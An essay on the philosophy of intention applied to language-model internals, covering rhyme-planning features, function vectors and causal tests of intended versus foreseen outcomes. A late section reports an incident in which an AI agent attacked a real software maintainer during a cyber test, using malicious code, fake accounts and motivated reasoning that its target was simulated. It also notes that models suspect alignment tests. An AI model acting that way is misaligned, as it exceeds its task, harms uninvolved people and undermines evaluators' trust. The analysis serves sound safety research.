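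An expectation can bring about its own fulfilment without being an intention. A nervous speaker may lose her thread because she is so sure she will, without intending to. Velleman excludes such cases by requiring that a desire for the outcome motivate the expectation, and that the expectation represent itself as working in this way. Marušić and Schwenkler require that the belief rest on practical reasoning, in which someone concludes that she will do something because it is a suitable means to an end or worthwhile in itself. This reasoning doesn't have to be conscious or explicit. According to the blog post *Setiya on intentional action* (2009), Setiya requires a "desire-like belief" about one's own reason for acting, which both motivates and represents the action. The post objects that this would rule out intentional action in animals without language.

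A next-word predictor's expectations are self-fulfilling whenever its estimates feed back into the text. It is less clear that they have the other features of an intention. The "rabbit" state may carry no information about who will write the word or why, and in pretraining the writer was always someone else. The model could expect the line to end in "rabbit" without expecting to end it that way itself, and without the expectation representing itself as the cause of that ending.

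It is harder to judge whether the model has practical grounds. The word "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and goes well with a carrot. A poet would treat these facts as reasons to choose the word, while a reader guessing the next word would treat them as evidence, because people who write couplets tend to choose words that rhyme and make sense. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that one consideration can serve in both ways. The difficulty of an exam might lead one student to expect to fail it and another to fail it deliberately, to prove a point. The students differ in how they base their conclusions on the exam's difficulty, and researchers can't identify this kind of difference in a model by looking at which features are active.

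One difference between predicting and intending might show up in behaviour. Someone who predicts an event and then accepts evidence that it won't happen has to revise the prediction. Someone who intends to do something and learns that it will be difficult can look for a way round the difficulty, or decide that it isn't worth the effort. We could test a model by changing the first few words of the second line so that "rabbit" is hard to reach. A prediction of "rabbit" should then weaken, whereas an intention might lead the model to find other words that get back to it. The steering experiments don't test this, because the researchers insert the state themselves and keep it in place.

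### Bratman's objection

The philosopher Michael Bratman rejects the cognitivists' starting point, that intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. In Bratman's example, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that, once he is on his bicycle, he often goes into autopilot and rides straight past. Bratman's claim is that the man can intend to stop without believing either that he will or that he won't.

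Bratman also objects that cognitivism fails to explain why we ought to intend the necessary means to our ends. If I intend to go to a concert and know that I need a ticket, I ought to intend to get one. Harman explains this by the need for consistent beliefs. I believe that I will go and that going requires a ticket, so I should believe that I will get one. But I could believe that without intending to get one, perhaps because I am wrong about what I intend. My beliefs would then be consistent, but my plan would still lack a step.

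Cognitivists can reply, at least to the first objection. Setiya's condition on intentional action, quoted in Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (2013), doesn't require full belief. It is enough that the person is more confident that he is doing the thing than he would otherwise be, or that he is doing it by doing other things that meet this condition. The cyclist might be more confident of stopping than he would be without the intention. Clark takes a middle position, on which intending to do something entails believing that one will do it, but the belief is not part of the intention.

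If Bratman is right, the probability that a network gives to "rabbit" is little help in deciding whether the network aims at that word. The probability might be high only because the earlier words in the line already make "rabbit" likely. A state could also push the text towards a word that remained unlikely because the line was difficult, as the bookshop case allows. Sinhababu notes that Bratman counts control of conduct among the central facts about intentions, so what matters is what the state does. But control alone isn't enough, because many things control behaviour without being about anything.

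### Ward's criterion

When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts. Saying that the firing represents the command "contract" adds nothing to the explanation of why the muscle contracts. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such a state a *trigger*, meaning one that reliably brings about a specific behaviour. The heart is another example, since it makes the blood distribute oxygen without telling it to. Ward asks what more a state must do to be a *directive representation*, one whose job is to bring about an outcome.

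Her answer starts with what we gain by describing a state as a representation. A cook who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the grocery store, ask a neighbour, visit the farmers' market or look in the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash she has. Her intention explains why her behaviour varies while the outcome stays the same. Ward finds the same pattern in the premotor cortex, a brain area that helps prepare movements. When an object is slippery or awkwardly shaped, a state there can bring about grasping with different fingers or from different starting positions. If a state always led to the same behaviour, an ordinary causal explanation would be enough.

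On Ward's account, a state that shapes behaviour is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome in a way that is decouplable from any particular behaviour. "Specific" means, roughly, that small changes in the state produce correspondingly small changes in the outcome. For example, the states in the cerebellum that keep us balanced help us throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing a ball, because they contribute to almost everything we do. "Decouplable" means that the state could bring about the outcome through different behaviours, even if in fact it always does so in the same way.

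Some philosophers hold nearly the opposite view, that a signal is more directive the more tightly it is tied to one response. Ward replies that they are classifying signals they already take to be representations. If tight coupling were the test of whether something is a representation at all, it would wrongly include the heart. She also rejects the proposal, which she finds in Carolyn Price's work, that what matters is whether one behaviour can serve different functions. A bacterium's flagellum propels it towards food at one time and away from danger at another, and it could do so however simple the bacterium's internal workings were.

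Ward allows that one state can both carry information about the world and shape behaviour, so her criterion does not in principle exclude a language model's estimates just because they are also forecasts. But the criterion requires less than intention does, since states of the premotor cortex can meet it.

### Does the "rabbit" state pass?

The steering experiments show that the "rabbit" state affects what the model writes. Its effect is fairly specific, since suppressing it or injecting a different word often changes the line's last word. A feature that kept the line grammatical would also be necessary for reaching "rabbit", but it would contribute equally to every other ending. The outcome may be less specific than the feature's name implies, though, as the "timid hare" example suggested.

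Decouplability is harder to establish. The model reached "rabbit" by writing "like a starving" in the carrot couplet and "the path of a lone white" in the poem about the moon, which looks like one outcome reached through two behaviours. The researchers had to inject the features in the second case, but it still counts because Ward's criterion concerns what a state could do.

However, the lines might differ only because the poems do. Suppose a state has no effect until the last word is due and then makes "rabbit" more probable, whatever the model has written in the meantime. The model would still write different lines with the same ending, but the state would only be a delayed trigger, like a motor neuron with a delay. To pass Ward's test, the state has to help produce the different words that lead up to "rabbit".

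Backward planning is therefore the important evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned backward in the carrot couplet, which supports counting its "rabbit" state as a directive representation. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen-3, so the rhyme states there may be closer to delayed triggers. The open models that Maar and colleagues tested fall somewhere in between, because the earlier words did make the rhyme more likely.

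Ward considers an objection that has some force here. If we divide behaviour finely enough, every trigger has several ways of producing its effect. The heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and a motor neuron can release its chemical signal at different points on the muscle. Ward sketches two replies. We could let the purposes of an explanation decide which differences matter, but then a state would be a representation only relative to some explanations. Or we could count two behaviours as different only when the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently, though she admits this reply still has to be worked out.

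A language model processes "like a starving" and "the path of a lone white" very differently, so on the second reply they are different behaviours. But a model processes almost any two phrases differently, so by this standard even a feature that merely makes a full stop more likely would count as flexible. A better sign of flexibility would be the kind of compensation Ward describes in grasping, where the movement changes to suit the object. Researchers could test for this by giving the second line several openings. If the same "rabbit" state led to different continuations that each suited their opening and still ended in "rabbit", it would play the same role in writing the line as the premotor state plays in moving the hand.

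### Function vectors

Language models can also pick up a task from examples. A model shown a few pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old", followed by "up", will usually answer "down". Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the internal state that carries the task in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They studied models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters on more than 40 simple tasks, including giving antonyms and translating words into French.

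For each task, they recorded the average output of every attention head over prompts with proper examples. They then scrambled the examples so that the answers no longer went with the questions, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the right answer gained:

effect of a head = P(right answer | scrambled prompt, head replaced) − P(right answer | scrambled prompt).

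In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, researchers took the ten attention heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for one task is that task's *function vector*, a list of numbers that they can add to the model's activations elsewhere.

Given a word and no examples, GPT-J did the right task 5.5% of the time, averaged over six tasks. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the figure rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only the questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, GPT-J never produced the antonym without the vector, but did so 61% of the time with it. With the vector, it produced antonyms about half the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for".

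Adding a function vector in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a task that later parts of the network carry out, rather than containing the answers itself. The vector also does more than make certain words more likely. When Todd and colleagues converted the antonym vector directly into words, they got "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". They then built a new vector to match the 100 most probable words, and its accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

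The vectors meet Ward's requirement of specificity, since different vectors make the model perform different tasks. Parts of a task can also be changed separately. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first country and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector made GPT-J give the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it worked from examples. The same arithmetic worked badly for some other tasks, including antonyms.

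Whether function vectors are decouplable depends on how we describe the behaviour. With the antonym vector active, a model answers "rare" to "common" and "down" to "up", so the vector isn't tied to a particular word. But a calculator's square-root key also gives different numbers for different inputs, and we wouldn't say that it reaches one outcome by different routes, because it always starts the same operation. Todd and colleagues write that a function vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure", although they don't have Ward's distinction in mind. The results with ordinary sentences suggest a little more flexibility, because the antonym could appear anywhere in the next five tokens. However, the researchers added the vector again at every token, so we can't attribute that flexibility to a single state.

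Later work also suggests that function vectors are less general than they first appeared. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven concepts from examples in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. In the four models they tested, a concept's vector from open questions was nearly orthogonal to its vector from multiple choice, meaning the two had almost no direction in common. They then looked for heads whose output stayed similar for one concept across formats, and summed those outputs to make *concept vectors*. These heads barely overlapped with the ones used to make function vectors.

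To compare the vectors, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French, and tried to steer the model towards antonyms. For the word "salty", these were the largest changes in Llama 3.1 70B, in percentage points:

| Format of the examples | Function vector raised | Concept vector raised |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" by 56 | "sweet" by 49 |
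| Open questions, French | "su" by 31 and "dou" by 27 (apparently the start of "sucré" and "doux") | "sweet" by 54 |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket by 53 | "sweet" by 35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice examples pushed the model towards the opening bracket of a multiple-choice answer, even though the prompt didn't call for one. This is consistent with Todd and colleagues' results, because the 20 other layouts they tried only varied the labels and separators around open questions. But it does change what we should say a function vector is for, since its content seems closer to "answer as these examples do" than to "give the antonym".

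Under Ward's criterion, a state with such narrow content could still be a directive representation, since an outcome can be as specific as we like. The finding is harder to reconcile with a general aim, such as giving antonyms, that a model pursues in whatever format the situation requires. Concept vectors are better candidates for such a general aim, but they steered the model less strongly when the formats matched and had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples. In these models, the states that represent the concept most abstractly are not the ones that contribute most to performance.

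### States that are active while the model reads

Williams raises a further difficulty in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. A model processes all of a long prompt before writing anything, and function vectors and features for upcoming words can be active during this time. Because the model isn't producing text yet, these states aren't directing any, and perhaps they only describe what the prompt is about. Williams concludes that whether such a state is descriptive or directive may depend on the stage of processing.

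*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers gave Gemma 3 models prompts with examples of one of 14 tasks, labeling each question "Q:" and each answer "A:". A probe could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at any of these labels. The researchers then patched the activations at each label into the matching place in a prompt without examples. Activations from the colon just before the answer often made the model do the task, while those from the other labels had almost no effect in most tasks. Li and colleagues call the widespread information "inert" and the effective state "just-in-time".

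The objection holds for much of what probes can find while a model reads a prompt, but not for the state at the last colon, which forms where the model is about to write. That state covers only a short stretch of what comes next. When the task was to do several different things in a row, it covered only the first, and the states for the later parts formed at the commas in between.

The objection doesn't rule out the "rabbit" state either. The line break is the last thing the model processes before it starts the second line, and suppressing the state there changes what it writes. A state can also form earlier in a prompt and have its effect later, because attention can retrieve it. Intentions often have delayed effects too. Someone who decides in the car to buy butter doesn't act on that decision until they are in the shop.

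A harder version of the objection is that the activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, because attention draws only on earlier tokens. If a user had typed both lines of the couplet, the model would have had the same "rabbit" state after the first line, even though it had no second line to write. A person guessing how someone else's couplet will end is in a different state of mind from a person deciding how to end her own, even if both are thinking of a rabbit. The network's state at the line break is the same in both situations, and the only difference is whether the program then uses the network's output.

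Ward's criterion may tolerate this, since it concerns what a state could bring about, and a shopping list is still a shopping list if the shop is closed. It is harder to reconcile with cognitivism, which holds that intentions and estimates rest on different grounds, because a state's grounds can't depend on what happens afterwards. Chat models may avoid the problem. The text they process marks whether the user or the model is speaking, so training could give them one state for a rhyme they expect to read and another for a rhyme they are about to write. Researchers could check by comparing the "rabbit" state in a couplet the user is writing with the state in one the model is writing.

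## How to tell an intended outcome from a foreseen one

Even if the "rabbit" state aims at something, it doesn't aim at everything it brings about. Some effects may be merely foreseen, like the bad night after three late coffees. A model that ends a line with "rabbit" also ends it with a noun, an animal's name and a six-letter word, and it may represent some of these facts in advance without aiming at them.

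### Direct and oblique intention

Jeremy Bentham drew the distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it was among the causes that led the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if the person expected it but the prospect of producing it was not among those causes. Bentham's examples are variations on the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel shot at the stag while thinking that he might well hit the king, he killed the king with oblique intention. If he shot the king to rob the body, the intention was direct, although the death was only a means to the robbery.

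Oblique intention requires only that someone foresees a consequence and acts anyway, which can be enough for blame. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) repeats the legal scholar Hal Ashton's example of a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the plane's insurance and so indirectly intends murder. (This is Francis Rhys Ward, not the Ward who proposed the criterion for directive representation.) The question of whether foresight amounts to intention is about direct intention, because a sense of "intention" that requires nothing more than foresight can't settle it.

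Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) contains the best-known modern example. Two bomber pilots want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to terrorise the population by bombing a school and killing the children in it. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that this will also kill the children in the school next door, and he has worried about it, but he has decided that destroying the plant is worth it. The pilots are equally sure that they will kill children, but only Terror Bomber intends to.

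Bratman finds the difference in what the expected deaths do in each pilot's thinking, and he gives three marks of an intended outcome:

- It poses problems about means. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example which bombs to use and when the school will be full. Strategic Bomber has no such problem to solve.
- It rules out conflicting plans. Suppose each pilot considers moving some troops, and realises that this would alarm the enemy into evacuating the school. Terror Bomber has to drop the idea, since it would defeat his plan. Strategic Bomber can go ahead.
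- The agent keeps track of it and adjusts if things go wrong. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes his target. Strategic Bomber still bombs the plant, and is probably relieved.

Bratman accepts that Strategic Bomber knowingly chose a package, the destruction of the plant together with the deaths, but denies that choosing a package means intending each part of it. Once Strategic Bomber has made the choice, he has no use for the deaths. This fits Bratman's wider theory, in which intentions are elements of plans.

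### The causal test

Bratman's marks describe what an agent goes on to do. Computer scientists have tried to capture the same difference by asking only what the agent would have chosen if things had been different. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. For Ward and colleagues, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to produce that outcome too. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. She wouldn't water them if they were going to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

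To write this down, let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a, which is the average value of its possible results to the agent, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. Let oₐ be the way an outcome O turns out if the agent does a. An agent who does a intends oₐ if there is some alternative action a′ such that

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed at oₐ).

The left side is the value of the agent's actual action. The right side is the value of a different action when O will turn out the same way regardless. "Fixed" means that something outside the situation sets O, overriding its usual causes, while O's own effects still follow. If the inequality holds, the agent preferred a because of its effect on O.

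The two bombers show how the test works. Suppose that each pilot assigns 100 to weakening the enemy, −40 to the children's deaths and −5 to the risk of flying the mission. In Strategic Bomber's case the bombs destroy the plant, which weakens the enemy, and they also kill the children. In Terror Bomber's case the bombs kill the children, and that weakens the enemy. For both, bombing is worth 100 − 40 − 5 = 55 and staying at home is worth 0, so both fly. We then fix one outcome at a time and compare again:

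| What will happen even if the pilot stays at home | Strategic Bomber: bomb or stay | Terror Bomber: bomb or stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 or 0 | 55 or 0 |
| The children die | 55 or −40 | 55 or 60 |
| The enemy weakens | 55 or 100 | 55 or 100 |

If the children are going to die anyway, Strategic Bomber still prefers to fly, because staying at home would leave the plant standing. This means he doesn't intend their deaths. Terror Bomber would now rather stay at home, because the deaths will weaken the enemy without him, so he does intend them. If instead the plant were going to be destroyed anyway, Strategic Bomber would also stay at home, where his utility would be 100 instead of 55. He therefore intends to destroy the plant.

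Both pilots are certain the deaths will happen, and both dislike them equally, at −40. The only difference is that in one case the deaths lead to something the pilot wants. The test therefore separates intending an outcome from foreseeing it and from wanting it for its own sake.

### Refining the test

Some actions have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she wouldn't give for only one of these reasons. If we fix one outcome, she still wants to give as long as the other two are worth the money, so the simple test would imply that she intends none of them. Both papers therefore allow us to fix a group of outcomes together, but the group must be the smallest that changes her choice. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives,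 because her choice would change even if we didn't fix that outcome.

Another difficulty is that an agent may act to affect something and get the wrong result. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if it happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define the intended result as the best one that the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that the best result may be one that the agent can't influence. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and is rewarded for the time people spend watching. Its best result is that a user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" in exactly that case. Ward and colleagues instead count an outcome as intended only in the circumstances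 where the agent's action affects it.

The result also depends on which alternatives we compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Daniel, a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally. He chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. Intuitively, he intends to support both schools and clinics. But if five schools were going to get support anyway, he would switch to the second programme for its extra clinic. He wouldn't switch if four clinics were going to get support anyway. So if the second programme is among the alternatives, the definition implies that he intends to support only schools. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the definition correctly implies that he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest principles for choosing alternatives, such as including whatever the agent would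 do by default, but they accept that people may disagree about the right model.

People may also disagree about how to divide up the outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the person who pulls the lever intends the first but not the second, because the collision stops the trolley whether or not it kills him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the death. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a similar problem about Terror Bomber, who only needs the children to seem dead until the war ends. The mathematics allows us to describe the case so that he doesn't intend to kill them, though that would be a strange conclusion.

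### Testing GPT-4

The inequality requires utilities, and nobody knows what a language model's utilities are, or whether it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural definition that doesn't use utilities. We fix an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. If it does, and no smaller intervention would have had the same effect, the system intended that outcome.

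Researchers tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4 by adding a sentence to a prompt. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to take the aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was coming, GPT-4 had, by the behavioural definition, intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

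In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana in the question, it stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it went on hinting at bananas. The apple version serves as a control, since almost any added sentence could change a model's answer. The researchers also made saying "monkey" a means to the outcome, by telling GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the conversation towards monkeys until the user said "monkey", then moved on to bananas.

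A third test gave an ambiguous result. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed when the user would have this knowledge anyway, so the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case it didn't intend to teach him. They also suggest that it may have recognised the subject from the start, and that the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, teaching him may have been intentional.

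This is a general problem with using prompts as interventions. Fixing an outcome is supposed to leave the agent's goals and other beliefs unchanged, but a sentence in a prompt can change all of them at once. The tests are also demonstrations of only a few exchanges each, on a model from 2023. The banana test is convincing about what the hints were for, but less convincing about whether GPT-4 had any aim beyond following the instruction.

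### Does a thermostat intend to warm the room?

The behavioural definition is also very permissive. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold, but would leave it off if something else were keeping the room at the right temperature. By the same reasoning that applied to GPT-4, the thermostat intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may cover "a very broad range of systems".

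The paper that proposes this definition applies it to programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin. Another program had trained with the coin in many places and stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so on this definition it intended to get the coin. The test found a real difference in which outcome each program's behaviour depends on. That is useful to know, but whether to call that dependence "intention" is a separate question.

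Ward and colleagues reply that the definition is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. They prove that if a system would make the best possible choice under every intervention, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so, the behavioural definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities. They think GPT-4 comes close enough, because it adapts to so many tasks. A thermostat doesn't. (How far good explanations of behaviour can justify ascribing intentions is the central question for interpretationism.)

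Bratman's marks exclude the thermostat more directly. It tracks the temperature and corrects for changes, which resembles the third mark, but it never has to work out how to warm the room, and it has no other plans that warming the room could rule out. Since a system can pass the causal test without having the other marks of intention, the test is best seen as a way to find out which outcome the system intends, if it has intentions.

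### The last word of the couplet

The "rabbit" state has at least a trace of each of Bratman's marks. It promotes "like a", which is a way of getting to "rabbit". When the state was suppressed, the model wrote "was a powerful" instead, so the state had apparently prevented wording that didn't fit "rabbit". The model still found a rhyme without "rabbit", which suggests that the rhyme is closer to being the aim and "rabbit" is a means to it. But this isn't strong evidence that the model adjusted to a setback, because the features for "habit" were already active.

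The causal test uses a different comparison, in which the line will end in "rabbit" whatever the model writes before it. If the model writes "like a" in order to reach "rabbit", it no longer needs to, so it should become less likely to write those words. A model that only forecasts the ending should become more likely to write "like a", because the ending is now certain. The test should therefore distinguish an aim from a forecast, even though the two have similar effects in many other cases.

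However, a poet would keep writing towards "rabbit" even if someone else were going to add it, because "His hunger was a powerful rabbit" makes no sense. The poet intends the line to rhyme and to make sense, and fixing the last word guarantees only the rhyme. The definitions allow us to fix both outcomes together, but no one can guarantee that a line will make sense whatever words it contains. So if a model kept writing towards a guaranteed "rabbit", it might be forecasting the ending or trying to write a good line.

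A better experiment would test whether the model writes a line to reach the rhyming word or only to fit with it. Researchers could choose first lines whose rhymes are hard to reach, so that the model has to make a detour, such as bringing an animal into a poem about tax returns. They would then tell the model to write a complete sentence, after which a program will print the rhyming word on its own line. They would have to tell it in advance, because forcing the last token at the sampling step can't affect earlier words. Control prompts would mention the same word but leave the model to reach it, since just reading "rabbit" may activate the "rabbit" features. If the detour disappeared only when the program was going to supply the word, the model had been making the detour to reach that word. If the detour remained, the ending was probably influencing the line in some other way.

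None of the couplet experiments does this. They change the model's internal state and leave the outcome dependent on what it writes. A clear result from such a test would show that the detour depends on having to reach the rhyme, as a means depends on its end. But a model only predicting what a human poet would write under the same instructions would also drop the detour, because the poet would. To rule that out, researchers would need other evidence that the aim belongs to the model rather than to a writer whose text it is predicting.

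### What Claude Mythos 5 was trying to do

The difference between intended and foreseen outcomes has also come up in a real incident, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. The testers had switched on internet access and disabled the models' cyber safeguards. UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. There were 19 such actions, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

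UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) summarises the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute still wasn't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

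Intention depends on what the agent believes. Both papers on the causal test use Roderick Chisholm's story of a man who sets out to kill his uncle, gets so nervous that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who happens to be the uncle. He doesn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he doesn't know the pedestrian is his uncle. If Mythos 5 believed the maintainer was simulated, it neither intended nor foresaw harm to a real person.

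Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by replaying the scenario with different facts. They took the record of the run just before the model submitted its code and condensed it into the kind of summary that agents routinely work from in long tasks. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. The model continued from there for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses so that nothing the model did reached the outside world. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether an attack would harm anyone.

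After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. Yet it went on with the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Its conduct therefore depended heavily on whether it was explicitly told not to attack, and hardly at all on whether the target was real.

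A larger set of 100 simulated scenarios supports the same conclusion. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and when it didn't, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Claude Opus 5 tried in 1% of runs, and when it didn't, it mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. The later Anthropic models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the lower rate may not mean that they would behave better outside a test.

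If the model had aimed to harm a real person, it should have mattered whether there was a real person to harm. It didn't matter in the replays, so they are evidence against direct intention to harm. They fit a worse version of the Strategic Bomber better. He counts the deaths as a reason against bombing, but in the replays evidence of harm didn't act as a reason to stop.

It is less certain that the model foresaw the harm while it was acting. Its answer to a direct question shows that it could draw the conclusion from the facts it had, but it may not have done so during the attack. In the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues studied that included an attack, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions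 for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they describe their evidence for the cause as indirect. If they are right, the model's motive to complete the task affected what it foresaw.

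The replays also don't show what the model did intend. They changed what the attack would do to someone, but the causal test requires changing what would happen without the attack. Researchers could give the model the flag and see whether it abandons the attack. They could also tell it that the maintainer already believes other users want the code, and see whether it still creates fake accounts. If it no longer created them, it would have intended the maintainer's false belief as a means, much as Terror Bomber intends the deaths.

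Even then, the problem raised by the loop version of the trolley case would come up again in another form. The model probably intended to get malicious code onto the maintainer's computer, because that was part of its route to the flag. Whether it also intended to harm the maintainer depends on whether we count the break-in and the harm as one outcome or two.

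## Settling on one outcome and planning around it

Bratman's three marks of an intended outcome come from a wider theory about what intentions are for. People can't think everything through at the moment of acting, and they have to coordinate their activities over time and with other people. So they decide some things in advance and let those decisions shape what they think about next. Someone who decides on Monday to visit her sister on Thursday can stop wondering what to do that day and start looking at trains. On Bratman's *planning theory*, intentions are the states that make this possible, and they usually belong to larger plans.

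### What an intention adds to a desire

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejects the view that an intention is only a combination of desires and beliefs. He could rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he can't do both. But it would be irrational to intend both, because intentions have to meet a requirement he calls strong consistency. A person must be able to combine all her intentions into one plan that could succeed if her beliefs are true.

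An intention isn't a judgement about which option is best, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bratman's objection to Donald Davidson, who took an intention to be an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Suppose two options are equally good, like the identical bales of hay in the story of Buridan's ass. A person can still pick one. She couldn't form that intention if it were a judgement that her option is better than the other, and if it were a judgement that her option is at least as good, she would have to intend both. So picking one adds something to her desires and judgements.

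As with Terror Bomber's intention, someone who decides to visit a sister on Thursday then has to work out how, because plans usually start out incomplete. The decision also filters out conflicting options. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* calls this filtering a "screen of admissibility", and also includes the condition that the agent believes the intended outcome is possible.

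On Bratman's view, the traveller's intention filters out other options because she treats her plan for Thursday as settled until something gives her reason to reconsider it. He denies that the intention is just one more reason against those options. If it were, a slightly more attractive invitation could outweigh it, and a foolish decision could create the deciding reason in its own favour.

Bratman calls this the stability of an intention. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* describes it as rational resistance to reconsideration, and stresses that it often involves no deliberation. The traveller has habits about when to reconsider her plan, so she doesn't decide each day to leave it alone. A cancelled train would make her reconsider, but an advertisement for a concert wouldn't. Good habits of this kind can make it rational not to reconsider a plan, though Bratman's argument doesn't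 defend following a habit for its own sake. Bratman (2016) treats stability as a norm of rational planning, along with consistency and the requirement to intend the means to one's ends.

### Williams's five properties

Iwan Williams draws heavily on Bratman for two of the five properties in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, commitment and planning. Williams looks for all five in two kinds of internal state. One is the function vector, which triggers a task such as giving antonyms. The other is the *output feature*, a feature that pushes a model towards a particular output, as "rabbit" does in the carrot couplet. In an interview about the preprint, Williams explained the properties and gave a verdict on each:

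| Property | What it involves in people | Verdict on the two kinds of state |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to change the world, not to describe it | Some evidence for both, with doubts about how training produced them and about their role while a model reads |
| Distance in time | People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years | Fairly good for both, but it is unclear how far ahead they reach |
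| Abstraction | A dancer may intend an exact movement, while a job-seeker may intend only to find something well paid | Fairly good for both, but it is unclear how abstract they get |
| Commitment | People settle on one of several incompatible options and stay with it | The weakest point for both |
| Planning | An intention calls for means and constrains other intentions | Fairly strong for output features; the function-vector research wasn't looking for it |

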